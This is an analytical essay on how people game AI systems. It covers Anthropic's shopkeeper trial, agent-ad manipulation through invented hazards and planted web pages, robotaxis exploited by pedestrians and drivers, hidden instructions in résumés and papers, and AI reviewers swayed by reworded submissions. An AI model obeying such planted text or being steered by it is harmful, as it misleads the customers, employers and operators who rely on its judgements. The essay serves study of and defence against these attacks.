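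### An AI shopkeeper that couldn't refuse a discount

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. Claude, nicknamed Claudius for the job, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked it into giving them many discount codes and some free items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

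The shop lost money, only partly because of discounts. Its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them below cost. Claudius also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, so it ran the shop badly even when nobody was trying to trick it.

Anthropic then switched to newer models and gave them better tools, including a display of what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and added a second AI as its manager. A later account, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that with the manager in place, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved requests for lenient treatment about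 eight times as often as it denied them.

Weeks with negative profit margins became rare, but Anthropic changed so many things that it's hard to say which helped. Anthropic credits the compulsory checks and better instructions more than the manager. Claudius's customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name for the manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive.

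When the novelty seemed to be wearing off, Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found their own ways to get things free. This suggests that a fall in one kind of exploit is poor evidence that an AI has become hard to exploit. But these customers were looking for weaknesses and had little to lose, so their behaviour doesn't show how often ordinary shoppers would try.

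### Sellers who steer an AI shopper

An AI shopping agent compares products for a customer and recommends a few, which gives sellers a reason to write for the agent. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, tested a method that exploits the agent's caution. A seller's listing says that the product is free of something the seller has made up, and pages planted elsewhere on the web describe that thing as harmful. An agent that looks it up may then mark down every competing product that lacks the same reassurance. The listing contains no false statement and doesn't criticise a rival, so it may not break the marketplace's rules.

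The researchers gave models from four companies lists of seven items, drawn from beauty products, supplements, job advertisements and rental homes, and measured how often the altered item reached the top two. When the warning appeared as a search result, Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok models often ranked the item no higher than before, and sometimes lower. The researchers suggest this is because developers train models to give retrieved text less weight than a user's own words.

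Greater ability didn't reliably protect a model. Among each company's models, the stronger one was more likely to look up the unfamiliar term. Looking it up exposes the model to the planted pages, which might also mislead a careful human shopper.

The researchers supplied the search results, so they didn't test whether planted pages would reach an agent through a real search engine. Such pages might, since most answer engines cited the invented protocol. There is no evidence yet that sellers are using the method.

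### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, used game theory to predict how people would treat self-driving cars. Crossing in front of a car resembles the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. In a simplified version, a pedestrian gains by stepping out if

T > p × C,

where T is the time saved, p is the chance that the car won't stop, and C is the cost of being hit, measured in the same units as T. If being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds, saving 10 seconds is worth the risk only if p is below 1 in 100,000. A human driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, so it makes sense to wait. If a robotaxi always stops in time, p is zero and stepping out always pays.

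According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians could "act with impunity" around self-driving cars, and that the cars might catch on more slowly because they would get stuck in city traffic. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that people would first have to recognise which cars are driverless. That is fairly easy with the white Jaguars Waymo uses as robotaxis, which have conspicuous sensors.

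Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a related theory in a laboratory. They asked 27 volunteers to make 20 crossings each in front of a real self-driving vehicle, which sometimes slowed down and sometimes didn't. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a loss, which pushed the contests towards an even split, so the percentage is weak evidence about pedestrians in general.

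The volunteers behaved as if a collision were no worse than a delay of about three seconds. This was less reckless than it sounds, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres a second and a person on board could stop it. That person had to make an emergency stop in three cases, and the volunteers involved said they had deliberately tested the safeguard and would have been less aggressive without it. They were exploiting the certainty that the vehicle would stop, much as Millard-Ball predicted.

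Findings from other studies conflict on whether people are bolder around driverless cars. *Wait or cross* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people said they were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one. It also describes a virtual-reality experiment in France in which participants hesitated longer in front of driverless cars. People may feel braver when answering a questionnaire, or they may need experience with the cars before they trust them to stop.

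### Drivers who cut in front of Waymos

The best evidence from real roads concerns motorists. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's recordings to compare 706 times a driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 times a driver cut in front of a human driver nearby.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
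| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers cutting in typically accepted gaps about two metres shorter in front of a Waymo than in front of other cars, although the tightest gaps were rarer. Some may have been taking advantage of a car that wouldn't retaliate, while others may have judged, correctly, that it would brake smoothly. Waymos also left more space ahead, which may have attracted drivers who wouldn't have cut in elsewhere.

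The researchers treat the higher speed of the cars cutting in as further evidence of exploitation. But those cars were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo behind them, so most were pulling away and needed less room. The measurements are also inconsistent, because the smallest distance during a manoeuvre should never exceed the gap at its start, yet the median smallest distance, 12.10 metres, is larger than the median starting gap. The difference between the two groups is suggestive, but somebody should check the distances before carmakers rely on them.

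Anecdotes are consistent with this. An Austin driver said on TikTok that she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, according to InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*. A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that other cars "dare to cut in front of it" because the robotaxi doesn't compete for lanes. These accounts show that some people have noticed how the cars drive, but not how many take advantage of it.

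A car that won't move if it might touch someone can also trap its passengers. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who kept a Waymo in place by blocking and hitting it. The car drove off only when he got distracted and stepped far enough away. Afterwards, one passenger stopped using Waymo at night.

### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has made its cars less deferential. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes a Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, as saying that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". Ludwick said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt the city's busy traffic. He didn't mention people taking advantage of the cars, so the change isn't evidence that gaming had become a serious problem.

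More assertive driving could still reduce gaming. In the theory that Soni and Fox tested, even a small chance that a vehicle won't give way makes people more careful, and the vehicle may only need to come uncomfortably close. But assertive driving can also unsettle people who weren't trying to exploit the vehicle. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have, but this doesn't show whether the more assertive style is safer than the old one.

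### Fifty robotaxis on a dead-end street

People can disrupt robotaxis by ordering rides they don't take. In July 2025 the San Francisco prankster Riley Walz gathered 50 people, who all ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at once and didn't get in. Each paid a $5 no-show fee, about $250 in total, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025). Waymo responded by disabling rides until the next morning, presumably only in that area (Hong, 2026, *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*).

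Like the drivers who switched off their apps at Reagan National Airport, the group exploited a system that treats each person's action as independent. One unwanted booking is a minor nuisance, but 50 can block a street. The pranksters had no reason to free-ride, because taking part was the fun. A higher no-show fee would discourage them but would also penalize customers who are just running late. Waymo could instead limit how many cars it sends to one dead end.

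### Which tricks people copied

Much of this evidence shows that a trick is possible or that people behave differently around AI. Evidence that people learned from one another is rarer.

| Behaviour | Kind of evidence | Did it spread between people? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing applications with AI | Measured on a large platform | Widely used, but the platform also offered a tool |
| Hiding instructions in papers | Count of public examples | Yes, on a small scale |
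| Talking an AI shopkeeper into discounts | Trial in one office | Yes, within the office |
| Steering shopping agents | Laboratory test | No sign of use outside it |
| Cutting in closer to Waymos | Measured on public roads | Unknown |
| Disabling robotaxis with traffic cones | News reports | Yes, through a viral video |
| Sending 50 Waymos to one street | News reports | One organised event |

Copied wording is the clearest sign that people pick up these exploits from each other. Seven of the 18 papers that Lin found contained exactly the same instruction, and most of the others shared wording with at least one other paper. Lin concludes that authors were passing templates around. Borrowers likewise sent copied dispute letters to credit bureaus. In Anthropic's office, customers bargained down their own prices by citing discounts that Claudius had already given out.

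Applicants on Freelancer.com had less need to learn from each other. Anyone with the right subscription could click a button to generate an application, and applicants used this tool for 14% of the applications sent between ChatGPT's release and July 2024. The researchers couldn't see who used outside tools such as ChatGPT, or how those people had heard of them.

The recordings of Waymos can't show whether motorists learned from each other, or even whether their behavior changed over time. A better test would measure gaps on the same roads from a robotaxi service's first week onward, to see whether they shrink as local drivers get used to the cars. The recordings also appear to date from 2021 or earlier, well before Waymo made its cars more assertive, so the gaps may be different now.

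The traffic cones are the best driving example of an exploit taught to strangers. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to immobilise an empty robotaxi by placing a cone on its bonnet, and said that "anyone can do it". The group was protesting against plans to let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in San Francisco. The video disappeared from TikTok, but people kept sharing it on other platforms, according to Fortune (2023). Walz's stunt also got plenty of attention, but repeating it takes 50 people. Hong, writing ten months after Walz publicised it, mentions no copies.

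## Whether the record of older platforms carries over to AI

There is still little evidence that people copy exploits against AI from one another. Ride-hailing, marketplaces, lending and search have a longer record. The argument for using that record to predict what will happen to AI has three premises.

1. Where a decision matters to people and they can see the result, some of them learn to move it.
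2. What they learn spreads, often before the operator reacts.
3. Deployed AI systems meet the same conditions.
4. So populations of users will game AI systems, in ways that testing before release will miss.

### Some people learn to move a decision

The drivers at Reagan National Airport and the loan officers who re-entered customers' debts both fit premise 1. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people need very little prompting. The researchers gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. People who heard that it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who heard that it learned mainly from listening time. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the rest, so the results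 probably don't just reflect a wish to please the researchers.

But people can act on a belief about an algorithm without learning how to change its output. In the Kenyan phone experiment, people who couldn't see the formula for income tended to do the opposite of what it rewarded. Hardt and colleagues note that concern about gaming is a common reason for keeping decision rules secret, especially in credit scoring. Yet people can do without the formula if they can retry quickly, as the loan officers did. Premise 1 therefore holds where people can see results soon and try again, and it is much weaker elsewhere.

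### How it spreads, and who does the learning

Premise 2 also has good support. Sellers on Amazon had usually finished their fake-review campaigns long before Amazon deleted the reviews. The best counterexample is OpenAI Five. The few strategies that beat it didn't spread far, perhaps because they took so much skill.

Another objection is that most of a population may never learn. In the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues studied, articles that rank or recommend products rose from 16% of promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. But among the 211 accounts active in both years, the median share rose only from 7% to 10%. Accounts that joined in 2025 produced half of that year's promotional articles, and 79% of their promotional articles ranked or recommended products. The most likely explanation is that a few organisers worked out what kind of article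 answer engines favoured and opened new accounts to publish it.

Here the exploit seems to have spread more by sale than by teaching. This makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, but it also lets operators and regulators focus on the sellers, a smaller group than the users.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three, because AI systems differ so much in what they show the people they judge.

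| AI system | When people see the result | What another attempt takes |
|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant that can give discounts | Within seconds | Another message |
| Robotaxi at a junction | Within seconds | Another crossing, with some risk |
| Answer engine | Hours to days after publishing a page | Another page, and many repeated questions |
| AI reviewer of a scientific paper | Weeks or months later | Another submission |
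| AI résumé screener | Often never | Another application |

Answer engines are hard to study because their answers are unstable, even though anyone can ask them questions. Martinez describes an audit in which 18% of the pages cited by Google's AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. In another study, ChatGPT didn't search the web when answering 57.8% of repeated questions.

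Because of this noise, a seller needs many trials to learn what works. Suppose that rewriting a page would raise its chance of a citation from 30% to 40%. The seller would need about 350 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The engine may change before the seller has collected all 700. A loan officer, by contrast, could see the effect of a change in one attempt.

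Software can ask 700 questions, though, and people can practise on some of the AI models that will judge them. A borrower can't run FICO's formula at home, but an author who suspects that reviewers use a popular chatbot can try the paper on the same chatbot before submitting it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises an experiment that automated this by revising a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's feedback while keeping the scientific evidence fixed. Across three reviewer models, the method succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Because authors can rehearse in this way, AI reviewers belong much closer to the top of the table.

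Premise 3 is therefore true of AI that responds at once or that people can practise on, but it is doubtful for a private screening system that never explains a rejection.

### What testing before release can miss

Even if all three premises hold, they imply only that people will game the system. To conclude that testing will miss the exploits, one must also assume that users will find exploits that testers don't.

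The simplest reason to expect AI users to find tricks that testers miss is that users have far more conversations. Suppose a trick comes up by chance once in 100,000 conversations. A team that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If users then have a million conversations a day, it will come up about ten times a day, and only one person has to notice it and post it.

A developer could now have AI testers hold ten million conversations before release, which would almost certainly expose this trick if the simulated customers behaved like real ones and the developer had a way to detect it. But some exploits don't exist yet during testing. Nobody can test an answer engine on a page a seller will write next month, and testing a single robotaxi thoroughly wouldn't reveal what happens when 50 people each order one to the same dead end.

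OpenAI Five is again the best evidence on the other side, since thousands of public games exposed no easy exploit. A narrow system trained against a huge range of opponents can be hard to exploit. The evidence supports the conclusion that testing will miss some exploits, particularly those that depend on many people or on material written after release, but not that it will miss most of them.

### One model behind many products

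Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider the worry that monoculture gives everyone "one big target", but aren't persuaded that this counts against it in general. They start from a model in which gaming raises one score a lot, while real improvement raises every score a little.

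Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trick adds 20 points on one hiring algorithm, and the same effort spent on training adds 6 points on any algorithm. If all employers use that one algorithm, the trick is the better choice. If five employers use five different algorithms, a candidate might still game one of them and hope for that job. But if every employer uses the average of all five, the trick adds only 4 points, while training still adds 6. A monoculture that averages different algorithms can therefore discourage gaming more than having each employer use a different one, although Hedden and Raghavan doubt that employers could easily combine their algorithms in practice.

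The protection depends on the algorithms having different weaknesses. If the trick also works on the other four at a fraction t of its full strength, it adds

(20 + 4 × 20t) / 5 = 4 + 16t

points to the average. Gaming beats training again once t exceeds one eighth.

Different companies' models seem to have a lot in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In simulated hiring, 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated,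 the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

These are shared mistakes, and nobody has shown that exploits carry over to the same extent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that how much monoculture one finds depends on the baseline for independence and on the models and questions compared. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models would often choose it, so 33% may be too low a baseline.

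Direct evidence on whether an exploit that works on one AI system works on others is mixed. The invented health scare that misled Claude and Gemini shopping agents mostly failed on GPT-5.4 and Grok. Most answer engines cited the made-up fuel-tank protocol, but they draw on different websites. Liu and colleagues found that two engines typically share only about a third of their 20 most-cited sites, so a seller who wants to reach every engine has to publish widely. Products built on the same model can also differ in their instructions and checks. Anthropic made its shopkeeper harder to exploit partly by requiring it to check prices before answering.

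Operators also have some choice of model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, for many tasks, several models are equally accurate but make different predictions about particular people. A lender could switch among such models at random, just as it could switch between two equally good rules. If the most accurate models keep growing more alike, lenders will have less variety to choose from.

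### Plain language and automated search

Gaming a credit score takes some knowledge of what it measures, whereas gaming a chatbot may take only one sentence, which someone else can supply. If skill had been the main barrier to gaming algorithms, one would expect very many people to hide instructions for AI screeners in their résumés, because doing so takes about a minute.

Most job applicants don't hide instructions to AI screeners in their résumés, even though they could write them in plain language. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports hidden instructions in 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés, or about 1%. The detector's precision was 86.1%, so about 280 of those résumés were probably flagged wrongly. But the detector also misses some, which is why the paper calls its figure a lower bound, and the true share could still be above 1%. Applicants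 may hold back because they are honest, fear being caught or doubt that it works, and being able to use plain language removes none of those reasons.

AI can also search for weaknesses. The best evidence comes from computer security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026, and *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. AI agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, because they search exhaustively and learn from failures immediately. But the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

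This supports the limited prediction that AI will shorten the search for loopholes that operators have tolerated because few people noticed them. An automated search might take an afternoon to find a loophole like the one in the daily limit on Uber's destination filter. The finding about novelty may not last. In December the NCSC took a more urgent tone in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

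Other parts of the security evidence transfer less well. An attacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a company trying to influence an answer engine may not know whether it has succeeded. Software makers can patch a bug, but a borrower who pays a credit card bill early is using the system as designed. The NCSC found the AI-assisted attacks "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, while many polite refund requests look like ordinary business. Hackers have also already decided to break the rules. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Similarly, a tool that finds loopholes doesn't by itself give an honest applicant a reason to use them.

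### Defences that older platforms lacked

Unlike a ranking formula that counts reviews regardless of who wrote them, a language model can take the source of a claim into account, and sometimes it does. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Wenxin repeated the bicycle brand's claim to be "king", but Google's AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion. Of 25 answers about a stock-tipping client, 19 mentioned its regulatory penalty, even though the network had published articles defending such clients.

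An AI that judges context can still be swayed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that reviewer models vary widely in how well they resist hidden instructions, but the reworded papers swayed models without containing any. The paper suggests that a reviewer model may still recognise a weakness but give it less weight. So models may get much better at spotting crude tricks and still be swayed by good presentation, as human judges are.

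Central updates help more clearly. The company behind a hosted model can change it for every user at once, while Colombia needed a new national survey to replace its poverty score. AI seems to speed up repairs too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. But the operator can only close exploits it knows about, and the update doesn't reach downloaded copies of open models. Everyone also gets the new version at the same time, so the next exploit can work just as widely. Retraining also has limits where people keep responding to the new rule.

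Detection has become very cheap. Checking a résumé for hidden text cost $0.0001, or about $20 for all 196,682 résumés. Acting on the result is harder, since roughly one flagged applicant in seven would be innocent. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon similarly warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An operator loses business when its AI wrongly blocks customers, while someone gaming the system loses little when an AI-generated attempt fails.

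An AI detector may also miss the same things as the AI it is checking. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading a less accurate one gives it too high a mark, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. A refund assistant and its AI supervisor could both be fooled by the same false story. Anthropic's AI manager, which approved lenient treatment far more often than it refused it, may have been an example.

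AI probably makes crude gaming easier both to attempt and to stop. Operators keep the advantage where they can check the underlying facts, such as whether a parcel exists, and gamers keep it where the only evidence is text.

### Gaming that left no record

Researchers chose the older cases because people had gamed those systems. The record leaves out systems that nobody tried to exploit, so it can't be used to estimate what share of algorithms get gamed. It also omits failed attempts, which makes gaming look more successful than it is, and undetected gaming, which makes it look rarer and easier to catch.

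The unnoticed part could be large. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of software flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements may be about different things, but if professional defenders need weeks to recognise a trend, a company with no fraud team could take much longer.

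Studies that count everyone, including people who failed or never tried, are a better guide to AI than the famous cases. OpenAI counted every game against its bot, and people rarely won. The résumé study counted every file, and *Publish to Perish* reported a hidden instruction that didn't seem to work. These studies suggest lower rates of attempts or success than the famous cases do, but three different systems are too few for a general estimate.

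### When a small minority matters

If only 1% of people game a system, whether the operator can reasonably ignore them depends on how the system allocates what people want. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, an AI picks ten to interview, and hiding an instruction to the AI in an application always secures an interview. On average, two of the 200 applicants will have hidden one, and they will take a fifth of the interviews. Two people would barely change a recommendation averaged over all 200.

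The share of people who adapt looks much larger in survey evidence. In Cen and colleagues' study, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on the platforms they used in real life. Some skipped songs they liked so that the platform wouldn't play too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. This technically meets the definition of gaming, because they changed what the algorithm observed without changing their tastes. But they wanted recommendations that suited them, which is also the platform's goal. Their behaviour is better called steering and left out of estimates of how many people would cheat a lender.

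### A score and a general assistant

A credit score is one number with one purpose, and the lender and the borrower may want different things from it. A general assistant does thousands of things, mostly for the person using it. Someone who finds a phrase that makes a chatbot write shorter emails has learned to change its output without taking anything from anyone, so we can infer little about such use from the record of older platforms.

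The record of older platforms applies much better when an assistant makes decisions on another party's behalf, such as granting refunds from a shop's money or ranking applicants for an employer. The assistant may be harder to protect from gaming than a credit score. A lender can give less weight to card balances once it knows that people manipulate them. Users can give an assistant any argument, so it has no fixed list of inputs and its operator may not know what to discount. The operator can still limit what the assistant can do, for example by capping refunds, without anticipating every story a customer might tell.

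### Five predictions

These predictions are our own inferences from the record, and the odds are rough judgements. Some can be resolved only if someone does a new study.

1. Answer engines will still cite invented material. If researchers repeat the fuel-tank test by 31 December 2027, with a new invention on sites that ten leading engines often cite, at least five engines will cite it within seven days (80%). A repeat in which four or fewer do so would refute this.

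2. Hidden instructions in résumés will stay uncommon. In a sample of at least 100,000 résumés submitted during 2027, the detector used in the 2026 study will flag fewer than 3% (75%). A share of 3% or more would refute this, and would suggest that cheap exploits spread further than the first count implied.

3. Most exploits won't carry over unchanged between companies' models. By 31 December 2028, a study will take at least ten exploits that people have publicly shared against one AI agent, and fewer than half will work on agents built on other companies' models (65%). If half or more work, monoculture is a bigger problem than the present evidence suggests.

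4. Customers will copy an exploit that testing missed. By 31 December 2027, a company will confirm that at least 100 customers used the same trick to get money, goods or discounts from its AI agent, and that it changed the agent after release to stop them (85%). The absence of any such confirmation by that date would refute this, although companies have reasons to keep quiet.

5. Enforcement will change paid articles more than it reduces them. A fresh search for the Chinese network's Bilibili accounts in October 2027 will find at least half as many posting promotional articles each month as in September 2026, with rankings in fewer than 30% of the titles (65%). A larger fall in active accounts would refute this by showing that enforcement had shrunk the business, and a return to rankings would refute it by showing that the change of format was temporary.
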